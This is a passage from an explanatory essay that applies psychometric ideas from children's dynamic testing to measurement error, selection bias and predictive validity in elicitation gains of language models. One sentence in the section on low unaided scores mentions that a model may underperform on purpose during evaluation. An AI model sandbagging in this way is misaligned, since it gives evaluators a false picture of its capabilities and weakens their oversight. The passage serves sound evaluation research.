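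The posttest also correlated less strongly with IQ among trained patients (0.57) than among those who were only retested (0.86), but the difference was not significant. Hendriks and colleagues take the lower correlation as a sign that the posttest contains different information after training, though it could equally contain more noise. The study did not follow the patients to a later outcome, so it can't show which posttest would have predicted better.

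Büchli and colleagues used larger groups and included an outcome measure, although it was the previous year's grades. They randomly assigned 279 children to a static test, a dynamic test with computer feedback, or the same dynamic test with feedback from an instructor sitting beside the child. Two weeks later, all the children took the static test.

| First session | Average retest score (out of 16) | First score's correlation with grades | Retest's correlation with grades | Variance in grades explained by both scores (estimated) |
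|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static test | 6.4 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 29% |
| Feedback from a computer | 7.8 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 24% |
| Feedback from an instructor | 9.7 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 9% |

Both kinds of feedback raised scores, but neither strengthened the correlation with grades. The instructor's feedback raised scores most, and the correlation was weakest in that group. The difference in correlation between that group and the static group could be due to chance (two-sided p ≈ 0.06).

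The static group also illustrates how much a second testing can add by itself. The first static score explains about 23% of the variance in grades, and adding the untaught retest raises this to 29%. That is about as much as a typical dynamic test added to static scores in the reading studies. (The estimates for the two feedback groups assume that the first score and the retest correlated equally in both, because the paper gives only a combined figure.)

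No child in the study took both a static and a dynamic test in the first session, so the results can't show whether a dynamic score would have improved prediction beyond a static score from the same day.

When Büchli and colleagues left out children whose grades averaged above 5.5 out of 6, the static test's correlation with grades fell to 0.16, while the computerized dynamic test's was 0.44. Dynamic tests may therefore be more useful for weaker pupils, as their advocates have long argued. But the researchers chose this analysis after looking at the data, and the gap was smaller at the retest (0.24 for the static test and 0.36 for the dynamic test).

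### Tasks that resemble the outcome

A test often predicts well because it uses the skill it is meant to predict. In a dynamic test of decoding, a child reads new words, which is much more like later reading than naming letters is. If the dynamic test predicts reading better than a letter-naming test does, the reason may be the task rather than the teaching included in the test. Researchers can check this by giving some children the same task without help, unless the children are beginners who would all score zero.

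Another check is whether the dynamic score predicts learning in a different subject. A general capacity to learn should help a child with fractions as well as with letters. Elliott and colleagues think dynamic tests based on school subjects will probably predict well only within their own subject. Such a test could still be valuable to a school, but it would measure readiness to learn that subject rather than general learning potential.

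Prior experience is a related problem, because a child who has already seen some of the material may seem to learn it quickly. *Dyslexia, the Amsterdam Way* (van der Molen, Snellings and colleagues, 2024) describes avoiding this problem with an artificial script in which Hebrew letters stand for Dutch speech sounds. All the children start from zero, so the score after training is also the gain and contains no pretest error.

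In one study, researchers gave 72 children with dyslexia and 46 typical readers 20 minutes of training in a new script. The speed and accuracy with which the children then matched letters to sounds classified 68.6% of them correctly, a modest result given that calling every child dyslexic would have been right 61% of the time. The typical readers also had more reading experience, which might have made the script easier to learn. To rule this out, the researchers tested children who could not yet read, and the task still predicted their later word reading.

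### Weak static tests

A dynamic test adds more to a weak set of static tests than to a strong one. Entering a static score into a regression does not fully control for the ability it measures. If a short IQ test is unreliable, real differences in IQ remain after controlling for its score, and any other test related to IQ can add prediction by measuring them. The same is true of a reliable test that covers only part of the ability. Added prediction is therefore better evidence when the static tests are reliable and include an earlier measure of the outcome itself.

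### Whether gains reflect general intelligence

Some psychologists think of learning potential as intelligence that a static test missed. Büchli and colleagues, for example, write that dynamic tests aim to give a fuller picture of reasoning ability and do not measure a new trait. In *Score gains on g-loaded tests* (2007), te Nijenhuis and colleagues found evidence against the idea that gains reflect general intelligence, the ability common to many different mental tests.

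Some tests reflect general intelligence more strongly than others. If an increase in general intelligence caused people's gains, the tests that reflect it most should show the largest gains. Te Nijenhuis and colleagues found the opposite pattern and concluded that the gains were unrelated to general intelligence.

This finding shows which tests have the largest average gains, but not directly which people gain most. More intelligent people could benefit more from a lesson even if it mainly taught a trick for one kind of puzzle. Whether they do is also hard to determine from individual gains, because subtracting the pretest can remove a correlation with IQ just as it can remove one with later achievement.

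If te Nijenhuis and colleagues are right, a large gain is not a sign of hidden general intelligence. Training might even make the posttest a poorer measure of intelligence, because part of the score would reflect what people had just learned about the puzzles. This would fit the weaker correlations with IQ among the trained patients and with grades among the children taught by an instructor, but both differences could be due to chance.

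A gain score could still measure a more specific capacity to learn. If so, it should improve predictions made from IQ mainly for outcomes that require similar learning. This would be a problem for anyone who uses gains on a puzzle test to estimate a child's general potential at school.

### Potential that later teaching does not reveal

Defenders of dynamic testing argue that critics read too much into failed predictions. In Elliott and colleagues' example of the struggling girl, the prediction fails because her school keeps teaching her as before.

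A related argument is that judging tests by how well they predict ordinary grades favours static ones. Suppose two children learn equally well from a good lesson, but one has had much worse schooling. That child will do worse on a static test and will probably keep getting lower grades at the same school. The static test predicts the lower grades because its score reflects the poor schooling. A dynamic test that makes up for some of the missed teaching will predict grades less well, even if it measures the children's capacity to learn more accurately.

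Jens Beckmann, a co-author of both papers, made a similar argument in 2006. As Büchli and colleagues summarize it, a valid learning test should sometimes be expected to correlate less strongly with outside criteria. Elliott and colleagues want researchers to choose an outcome that follows from what the particular test is meant to measure. It would be wrong to require every dynamic test to predict grades better than every static test.

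The defence is reasonable, but it can become impossible to test. If a strong prediction supports the dynamic test and a weak one shows only that schools waste potential, no result can count against the test. Büchli and colleagues come close to this position. They had expected the dynamic scores to correlate more strongly with grades, but suggest that the weak correlation in the instructor group might be "good news", because the test may capture potential that grades miss. Their more ordinary explanation is that the instructor may have kept children on task, so their scores no longer reflected the self-control that helps them get good grades.

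The defence is testable only if its proponents specify beforehand when the score should predict well. If potential shows only under good teaching, a dynamic score should predict achievement better among children who get good teaching than among those who continue with their usual teaching. Researchers could give all the children the dynamic test and then randomly assign them to good teaching or their usual teaching. Equally accurate prediction in both groups would count against the claim, as would finding that a retest without teaching predicted the response to good teaching as well as the dynamic score did.

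Such a study would need about 280 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between correlations of 0.50 and 0.30. The study of third-grade word problems by Fuchs and colleagues randomly assigned children to two kinds of teaching, but it had only 122 children in total.

### Predicting the response to tutoring and treatment

A more practical test is whether the dynamic score predicts who benefits among children who all receive extra teaching. Cho, Compton and colleagues ran this test in *Examining the Predictive Validity of a Dynamic Assessment of Decoding* (2014), with 134 American first-graders who had made too little progress during six weeks of monitoring in ordinary lessons. The children had small-group reading tutoring for 14 weeks and took a short word-reading test every week.

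The dynamic score predicted both how fast the children improved and the level they reached. It explained 3% to 13% of the variance that other predictors did not, depending on the outcome and on which predictors the researchers included. The other predictors were static decoding tests, earlier progress in ordinary lessons, and a set of measures that included phonemic awareness, vocabulary and IQ. Earlier progress is an especially demanding comparison because it also measures how well a child responds to teaching.

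This is some of the best evidence that a dynamic test measures something about learning. Even so, the rate of improvement is more relevant than the final level, which also depends on where a child started. Because all the children in the analysis had tutoring, the results can't show whether the score predicted their response to tutoring or progress they would have made anyway.

Aravena, Tijms and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting responsiveness to intervention in dyslexia using dynamic assessment*, used the artificial script with 55 Dutch children aged 7 to 11 who had dyslexia. The children spent 20 minutes playing a computer game that taught them eight letter–sound pairs, without being told its purpose. They then matched letters to sounds and read words in the new script. Afterwards they had about ten months of specialized treatment, and the researchers tested their reading and spelling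 before and after it.

The speed of matching letters to sounds explained another 17% of the variance in reading accuracy after treatment, with accuracy before treatment held constant. It explained another 6% for reading speed and almost nothing for spelling. Because there were so few children, the true value for reading accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 34%.

A weak baseline may explain part of the result. The accuracy test had a retest reliability of 0.73, and accuracy before treatment explained 19% of the variance in accuracy afterwards. The reading-speed test had a reliability of 0.95 and left less variance for the dynamic test to explain. But two standard static measures, phonological awareness and rapid naming, added at most 2% over the same baseline. The dynamic test therefore seems to have measured something relevant that they did not, probably a fairly specific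 ability to learn and use letter–sound links.

Neither study had a group that took the dynamic test without the teaching. Vogelaar, de Vreeze-Westgeest and colleagues (2025) included one in *Predicting The Receptiveness to Clinical Dyslexia Interventions*. They gave 42 Dutch children with dyslexia a reading and writing test twice and trained half of them in between. The trained children improved no more between the tests than the others did. All the children then had 38 weekly treatment sessions.

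Vogelaar and colleagues then used the four posttest scores to predict six outcomes after treatment, separately for trained and untrained children. The scores explained 67% of the variance in word reading among trained children and 51% among untrained children. For spelling dictated words, the figures were 75% and 65%. For reading made-up words, the scores explained more of the variance among untrained children (50%) than among trained children (22%).

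The researchers conclude that the dynamic scores were the better predictors, but they did not test the differences between the groups. With 21 children and four predictors, even random scores would explain 20% of the variance on average. The regressions also left out how well the children read before treatment, although the children had already taken parallel forms of several of the outcome tests. The scores may therefore have predicted which children read and spelled well both before and after treatment, rather than which children benefited from it.

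## Measurement error in the elicitation gains of language models

Evaluators also test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with and without help. A model might answer half the questions on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) without help, and more when given worked examples, a calculator or several attempts. Giving this help is called elicitation. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), a guide by government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union, defines elicitation as unlocking or enhancing a model's abilities after training in order to measure them.

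The elicitation gain is the model's score with elicitation minus its score without it. The unaided score corresponds to the pretest, elicitation to the teaching, and the elicited score to the posttest.

Evaluators measure elicited scores mainly because an unaided test may miss what skilled or malicious users could get a model to do. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have sometimes brought out a model's abilities long after its release. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. A large gain can therefore look like a sign of hidden capability, much as some psychologists read a child's gain as a sign of potential.

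The comparison with teaching is imperfect, because the help usually stays in place during the second test and only training changes the model itself. A model given a calculator, for example, has not learned arithmetic. Its elicited score is more like the score a child reaches with hints than the one a child reaches alone after a lesson.

### Rerunning a model

Unless the elicitation includes training, a model starts every test in the same state and retains nothing from the last one. Evaluators can therefore use the same questions with and without help, and a second unaided test should show no gain on average. By contrast, the psychiatric patients whom Hendriks and colleagues retested without training solved about two more problems out of ten on the second test.

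Evaluators can also ask a model the same question many times, which testers can't easily do with people, because people remember their earlier attempts. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so they may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this run-to-run noise from the error that comes from the choice of questions.

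Averaging over many runs removes run-to-run noise but not the error from the choice of questions. Suppose a model gives the same answers every time and gets 50 of 100 questions right. It could easily get 45 or 55 on another 100 questions of the same kind, and rerunning the first set would not reveal this variation.

Whether this second error matters depends on the claim. *New Report* (2026), from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. In its analysis of 22 models, some pairs could differ significantly in accuracy on the benchmark but not on the wider universe. Claims about hidden capability are nearly always about the wider universe, so their margin of error has to include the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

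Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, doesn't make a test more precise the way averaging repeated runs does. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right varies evenly from 0 to 1. At the lowest temperature, the model always gives its likelier answer, so it always gets the same half of the questions right. This removes the run-to-run noise but triples the variance between questions, so the total error is the same as for a single run at the normal setting.

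### A gain of 10 points on 200 questions

Suppose a model answers 200 questions once without help and once with it, and its score rises from 50% to 60%. If an evaluator treats the two scores as independent, the standard error of the gain is:

√(0.50 × 0.50 / 200 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 200) = 4.9 percentage points

The gain is then 10 ± 9.7 points, with 95% confidence, so the true gain could be almost nothing.

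But the scores are not independent, because the model answered the same questions both times. An unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores but affects their difference much less. Cronbach and Furby described linked errors of this kind, and an evaluator with question-by-question results can measure the link directly.

Suppose the model gets 30 questions (15%) right only with help and 10 (5%) right only without it. The other 160 have the same result both times. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the variance per question as the share of questions whose result changed minus the square of the gain. Here that is 0.20 − 0.10², or 0.19, and the standard error is √(0.19 / 200), or 3.1 points. The gain is now 10 ± 6.0 points.

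Readers can't calculate this margin from the two totals alone. The same rise from 50% to 60% would have a margin of 4.2 points if 20 questions were newly right and none newly wrong, but 9.7 points, the same as for independent scores, if 60 were newly right and 40 newly wrong. When a paper reports only totals, a rule of thumb from Wang may help. Across many pairs of models, the standard error of the difference between two models on the same questions was about as large as the standard error of one model's score. In the example, this gives a standard error of 3.5 points, close to 3.1.

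Reruns narrow the margin further. If two-thirds of the variance of 0.19 is run-to-run noise, averaging ten runs with help and ten without reduces the margin from 6.0 points to 3.8. Unlimited runs would reduce it only to 3.5, and a smaller margin requires more questions. Wang gives similar figures for HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 questions. If the evaluator runs two typical models once each and treats their scores as independent, scores near 50% must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant. Pairing the questions lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

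The margin will be too narrow if the questions come in groups. DROP, a reading benchmark, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, so a model that misreads one passage may get several questions wrong. Miller found that allowing for this made the standard error about three times as large. Other sources of error are easy to leave out too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Solomon Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. If that were true in the example, the 6-point margin should be between 10 and 15 points.

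### Ranking models by their gains

An evaluator might also want to know which of several models gains most from elicitation. As with children, how reliably observed gains can rank the models depends on how much the true gains differ. If the true gains have a standard deviation of 3 points across models and each observed gain has a standard error of 3.1, the reliability of the gains is 3² / (3² + 3.1²), or about 0.48. About half the variation in observed gains is then error, even though a 10-point gain for any one model is clearly above zero.

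The table shows how more questions and more runs would help, again assuming that run-to-run noise makes up two-thirds of the error variance in a single run.

| Questions | Runs with and without help | Standard error of a gain (points) | Reliability across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 3.1 | 0.49 |
| 200 | 10 | 1.9 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.92 |

These reliabilities are much easier to reach for models' gains than for children's. Few children would answer 1,000 questions, but a model can answer them ten times if the evaluator can pay for the computing.

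The standard deviation of 3 points is an assumption. An evaluator can estimate it by subtracting the error variance from the variance of the observed gains and taking the square root. If the observed gains of a group of models have a standard deviation of 4.3 points and each has a standard error of 3.1, the true gains have a standard deviation of √(4.3² − 3.1²), or about 3. With only five or ten models, this estimate will be rough. Closely matched models probably differ less in their true gains than a mixture of old and new models, so a reliability calculated for the mixture would be too high for the closely matched ones.

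The calculation also treats the errors in different models' gains as unrelated. If all the models answer the same questions, some of the error is probably shared. For example, the 200 questions might happen to include many on which a calculator helps. Every model's measured gain would then be too large by a similar amount, but the ranking would barely change.

### Keeping the best of several methods

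Evaluators usually try several ways of helping a model and report the best, which introduces a bias that the margins above do not include.

Suppose an evaluator tries ten methods on 200 questions, and none of the methods helps. The model's true score is 50% with every method, and each observed score has a standard error of 3.5 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the ten scores will be about 1.54 standard errors too high on average. The evaluator will report a gain of about 5 points when the true gain is zero.

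The bias is smaller when all ten methods use the same questions, because they share part of the error, and that part can't favour one method over another. If the methods' errors correlate at 0.6, about as strongly as the two scores in the worked example, the bias falls to about 3.4 points.

Unequal effort can also distort comparisons between models. With independent errors, the higher score from two equally good methods is only about 2 points too high. An evaluator who tries ten methods on one model and two on another will therefore tend to find a difference of more than 3 points between equally capable models. This could easily happen when a company compares its new model with a competitor's.

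*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines a similar problem on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by people's votes. It simulates a company that privately tests 20 versions of a model and publishes only the best, which raises its top score by about 50 points on the site's scale. The simulated versions differed in skill, so some of the increase was real.

Public leaderboards have the same bias even when nobody hides any results, because the top entry is partly the luckiest. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated in *SOTA or Luck?* that the top scores on 14 benchmarks were between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points too high. One of these benchmarks was SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software-engineering tasks. Its entries can combine a model with a particular set of tools and instructions, so the leaderboard partly ranks methods of elicitation. The top two of its 173 entries both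 scored 79.2%, which Xu and colleagues reduced to 78.3%. That correction is larger than 7 of the 13 increases in the record score during 2025.

The bias can be much larger when an evaluator chooses among methods repeatedly on a small set of questions. Hu and Tang had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions over many rounds. In each round the model proposed four new versions, and a program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. Hu and Tang then measured the true gain on 600 questions not used for selection.

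| Questions used to choose | Average overstatement of the gain after 11 to 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| 16 | 13.6 points |
| 64 | 7.2 points |
| 256 | 1.7 points |

In a separate set of runs, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites after the first round were real improvements. A process that mostly proposes harmful changes can therefore appear to improve steadily if it keeps whatever happens to score well. Two published programs for improving prompts also overstated their gains with 16 questions, GEPA by up to 26 points and MIPROv2 by up to 7.

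With more questions and fewer rounds, the bias may be modest. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for eleven models on mathematics and law questions. The best prompt's score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and the tuning program. But the reference weights all the shortlisted prompts nearly equally, so part of this difference arises because the best prompt really was better than the rest. A fairer comparison is with another of their methods, which repeatedly chose a prompt on half the questions and scored it on the other half. The best prompt's score on the questions used to choose it was only 0.7 to 0.9 points above that method's result.

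Even a bias of that size can change a conclusion when the true gain is small. One of the eleven models, GLM-4, scored 25.5% on the mathematics questions with its default prompt. With the smallest tuning budget, its best tuned prompt scored 25.7% on the questions used to select it, but prompts chosen in the same way averaged 24.5% on separate questions, which is below the default score.

### Confirming the gain on fresh questions

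Evaluators can remove this bias by choosing the method on one set of questions and measuring the gain on another. Luck on the first set does not carry over to the second, however many methods they tried. The unaided score also has to come from the second set, or the gain will compare scores on different questions and lose the benefit of pairing.

The International Network calls failure to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests dividing a benchmark into three parts: a few questions for exploring, 70% to 80% for tuning, and 20% to 30% for the final result. The AI Security Institute's protocol similarly requires a proper baseline, a pilot study and precautions against data leakage, where information about the test questions gets into the tuning. The Institute also asks researchers to report methods that failed. It says this avoids duplicated effort,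 but it also lets readers see how many methods the best one was chosen from.

Fresh questions remove the bias but make the estimate less precise. If an evaluator with 200 questions keeps a quarter of them for the final result, the gain in the worked example is measured on 50 questions and becomes 10 ± 12 points. Hu and Tang found that measuring the gain on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points. The International Network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the number of questions matters more than the share kept back.

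Evaluators with few questions can make fuller use of them by splitting the benchmark many times, as Zhang and colleagues did, and averaging the results. Each question then helps to choose the method in some splits and to score it in others, but never does both in the same split. However, the average describes the whole procedure of choosing a method rather than any one method, because different methods may score best in different splits.

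Xu and colleagues instead estimate the bias and subtract it. They checked this by ranking models on half the tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The winner's original score was off by an average of 2.38 points, and the corrected score by 0.73. The correction doesn't require setting any questions aside, but it does require the results of every entry on every task, so an evaluator who has kept only the best method's results can't use it.

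### Low unaided scores

Evaluators looking for hidden capability may start with models that score surprisingly low without help. Some of the measured gain is then likely to be regression to the mean, as it is when a school selects low-scoring children.

Suppose the models' true unaided scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, and each observed score, from 200 questions, has a standard error of 3.5. A model that scores 12 points below the average has a true score only about 8 points below it, and the other 4 points or so are measurement error. If the evaluator measures the elicited score on new questions and subtracts the old unaided score, the gain will be about 4 points too large.

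If the evaluator reuses the old questions, much of the bad luck will also lower the elicited score. With the figures from the worked example, about 60% of it carries over, so the gain is only about 1.6 points too large. The best solution is to test the chosen model again on new questions, both with and without help. Unlike a child, a model gets no practice from this second pretest, and the retest requires only more computing.

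If an unaided score is low because of the prompt's wording, more runs and more questions won't correct it. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) reports tests of embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare their meanings. Some published scores, each from a single default prompt, were far below what the same model typically reached with other prompts, and others were unusually high. If chat models behave similarly, an evaluator who starts with an unlucky prompt will find a large gain from almost any change. The model would resemble the child who misunderstood the pretest instructions. Averaging the unaided score over several ordinary prompts would give a fairer baseline.

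A model may also underperform on purpose, as *The Elicitation Game* discusses. The methods in this section will not correct this because it is not random error.

### Saturated benchmarks

Language models improve so quickly that many benchmarks soon show ceiling effects. The International Network calls a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer usefully distinguish the strongest models.

A model that scores 94% without help can gain at most 6 points. Suppose that on a 200-question benchmark, elicitation corrects 8 wrong answers but makes 2 right answers wrong, so the score rises to 97%. The model now makes half as many errors, but the gain is 3 ± 3.1 points and could be due to chance.

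Raw gains can also make elicitation seem to matter less for newer models. If help takes an older model from 40% to 60% and a newer one from 94% to 97%, the raw gains are 20 and 3 points, but the log-odds gains are nearly equal, at 0.81 and 0.72. As with children, the answers alone can't show which scale is right. Still, a fall in raw gains near the ceiling is poor evidence that newer models have less left to elicit.

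Some elicitation gains near the ceiling reflect only a change in scoring. If an evaluator gives a model ten attempts at each question and counts the question as solved when any attempt is right, the score can hardly fall. A model that guesses at random on four-option questions would rise from 25% to 94%. The International Network therefore asks evaluators to report how many attempts a model had and how they combined the results.

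Harder benchmarks leave more room for gains, but they tend to have few tasks because difficult tasks are expensive to write and check. Wang points out that benchmarks of long practical tasks often have fewer than 1,000 of them, and that Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, has fewer than 100. With 80 tasks, the gain in the worked example would be 10 ± 9.6 points.

When models solve some of a benchmark's tasks and fail others, a gain of a few tasks can be due to chance, however hard the tasks are. Some people argue that very hard tasks need smaller samples, since a model can't solve them by guessing. Wang accepts this for something like an important open problem, where a single solution would be impressive.

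## Whether assisted scores of language models predict other results

Even when a model's assisted score is accurate, an evaluator still has to find out what it predicts. Some researchers have checked whether the models that score best with help on one benchmark also score best with help on others. This measures agreement between tests, as when two dynamic tests rank children in the same order. Others have given models more training and checked whether earlier scores predicted the results, which is closer to predictive validity. There is stronger evidence for agreement than for prediction.

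In most of these studies, the help is fine-tuning. This is further training on examples of a particular task, so it is more like teaching than a prompt or a calculator is.

### Equal preparation before the test

Some models are better prepared for a benchmark than others. Their developers may have added question-and-answer text to the training data, or chosen the data by seeing what raised benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. It is not cheating, because the training data doesn't include the actual test questions. They compare it to altitude training, which gave some runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organizers did not ban it, and other athletes took it up.

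Their remedy is to fine-tune every model on the same task data before scoring it, a method now called train-before-test. They tried it on 56 base models, which have not yet been tuned to follow instructions, using MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Before this fine-tuning, models from after November 2023 did much better than older ones trained with the same amount of computing. The fine-tuning almost eliminated the difference.

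The researchers then reproduced this pattern by fine-tuning copies of the larger old models on the task, which gave the copies a similar lead over the originals. Fine-tuning both groups removed the lead again.

| Comparison | Benchmark | Gap before equal preparation (points) | Gap after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models | MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer and older models | GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
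| Older models with and without task training | MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Older models with and without task training | GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |

On MMLU, much of the newer models' lead seems to have come from the multiple-choice format. The lead fell from about 7 points to less than 1 when the researchers stopped listing the options and instead checked which answer a model assigned the highest probability as a continuation of the question. On two other benchmarks, which normally use this second method, the newer models had almost no lead, but they led by 11 to 12 points when the researchers rewrote the benchmarks as multiple-choice tests.

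The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because the models were first trained on about 600,000 mathematics examples, enough to teach a model some mathematics. The older models may have caught up partly by learning mathematics that the newer ones had already learned, and not just by adapting to the test.

### Agreement across 24 benchmarks

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, which produced 1,464 tuned models. They then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

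Preparation raised the average tau between two benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. If there are no ties, this means that the average share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order rose from 76% to 88%, so preparation halved the share on which they disagreed. For the two mathematics benchmarks, tau rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

Unaided scores can predict performance on other tasks poorly. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) finds that a model's rank on commonsense benchmarks typically differs from its rank on other tasks by six or seven places.

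Part of the agreement that Zhang and colleagues found comes from the wide range of models, which had from 70 million to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Most benchmarks would put the largest well ahead of the smallest. Suppose the models' general ability has a standard deviation of 15 points, and each benchmark adds its own differences with a standard deviation of 5. Scores on two benchmarks then correlate at 0.90. Among models of similar size, general ability might have a standard deviation of only 3 points, and scores on the same two benchmarks would then correlate at 0.26. Someone choosing between two similar models should therefore expect less agreement than the average suggests.

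Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks because of anomalies in fine-tuning, such as training that failed to improve more than a fifth of the models. The exclusions are understandable, but they remove some cases where the method might have worked worst.

For base models, unaided perplexity (how badly a model predicts the next words of ordinary text) predicted assisted scores about as well as assisted scores on different benchmarks agreed with one another. Perplexity before fine-tuning had an average tau of 0.78 with benchmark rankings after fine-tuning. For models already tuned to follow instructions, the average tau was only 0.51, probably because that tuning tends to improve benchmark scores while making the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

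The amount of computing used to train a model may be an even better predictor. In the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, a regression on training compute and on whether a model was new or old explained 99% of the variance in MMLU scores after equal preparation, and 96% for GSM8K. Compute accounted for nearly all of this, since the difference between new and old models had almost disappeared. The assisted score would therefore have had little incremental validity for anyone who already knew the compute. It could add more when developers don't disclose compute, or when models differ less in size.

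### The models that gained most

In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) used reinforcement learning to prepare models without a separate set of training examples. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They first trained the model on one problem with a known answer. They then trained it on the benchmark's own questions without using the correct answers, rewarding each answer that matched the model's most frequent answer over 32 attempts. They call this "alignment", meaning alignment to the task.

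They applied it to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for mathematics, and to variants that other researchers had fine-tuned to reason better. In the original papers, the variants scored 27 points higher than the base model on average. After alignment, the gap almost vanished, except for a model that DeepSeek had distilled (trained on the answers of a much stronger model), which kept its lead.

Results for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters show the same pattern.

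| Benchmark | Model | Published score | Score after alignment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Base | 0.6 | 40.5 | 39.9 |
| MATH500 | Fine-tuned | 50.0 | 46.3 | −3.7 |
| OlympiadBench | Base | 0.1 | 9.6 | 9.5 |
| OlympiadBench | Fine-tuned | 14.7 | 12.5 | −2.2 |

(The fine-tuned model's apparent losses may come from differences in testing, since the published scores are from other researchers.)

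When both models had help on MATH500, the base model still scored about 6 points lower than the fine-tuned one, although its much larger gain would suggest far more potential. That gain mainly reflects how unfamiliar the test was to the base model, while the assisted scores measure what each model could do once both had prepared.

The older models in the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also gained most. On GSM8K they gained about 19 points more than newer models trained with the same compute, and their final scores matched. Subtracting the unaided score causes the same problem here as in children's tests. If help brings every model to the same score, ranking models by gain reverses their unaided ranking.

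A gain can still show how much an unaided test understates a model. Wang and Heckel tested models on diagnosing patients from their history, examination, laboratory results and scans. Alignment raised the accuracy of Gemma-3-1B, a small general model, from 21.9% to 42.3%, and that of MedGemma-3-4B, a larger medical model, from 69.4% to 86%. The small model gained more, 20 points compared with 17, but this is no reason to prefer it for diagnosis, because it was still much less accurate.

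Wang and Heckel conclude that many published improvements in reasoning may really be improvements in familiarity with the task. Their results support this, but the base model may instead have caught up because it learned to reason better during alignment, as the variants had during their own training. Alignment is itself reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, similar to the training several of the variants had received. One labelled problem can't teach much mathematics, which favours Wang and Heckel's view, but hundreds of further steps of practice might teach more.

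Models that practised on half of MATH500 scored almost as high on the other half, so memorizing the practice questions is unlikely to explain their gains. This result doesn't show whether the models became better at reasoning or only more familiar with this kind of problem.

### Predicting the result of reinforcement learning

Developers often train a reasoning model in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked solutions. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for correct answers. The second stage is expensive, so developers would like to use scores after the first stage to choose which version to keep training.

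Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models, using more than a million GPU hours, to test whether scores after supervised training predict scores after reinforcement learning. In many cases, the model that scored best after supervised training did not score best after reinforcement learning. Training on the shortest solutions raised scores quickly, but these models then gained less from reinforcement learning than models trained on a random selection. Repeating the same examples also tended to raise scores after supervised training more than final scores. For Qwen3-4B, repetition raised the score after supervised training well above the base model's, but the final result got worse.

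All the versions of a model started from the same base model, so their gains from supervised training rank them in the same order as their assisted scores. These results are therefore equally strong evidence against gains and assisted scores as predictors.

Two other measurements did better: the chance that at least one of 64 attempts at a problem is right, and the model's loss on worked solutions it had not trained on, which measures how badly it predicts them. The table gives each measurement's rank correlation with results after reinforcement learning, ignoring the sign for loss.

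| What differed between versions | Model | Score after supervised training | Success within 64 attempts | Loss on unseen solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and repetitions | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Number of examples and repetitions | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Choice of examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | 0.94 | Not comparable |
| Choice of examples | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | 0.98 | Not comparable |

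The ordinary scores were still useful, with correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8, but a developer who picked the top scorer could easily miss the best version. Loss is a fair way to compare versions only when they learned from the same kind of data. Otherwise, one version may have a lower loss simply because it trained on solutions more like the unseen ones.

Success within many attempts probably predicts well because reinforcement learning can reward a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces one. Suppose model A always solves 50 of 100 problems and never solves the others. Model B always solves 30, has a 20% chance on each of another 50, and never solves the last 20. On a single attempt, A averages 50% and B 40%. Within 64 attempts, B will solve almost exactly 80% and A still 50%. If training makes each model reliable on the problems it can sometimes solve, B will overtake A.

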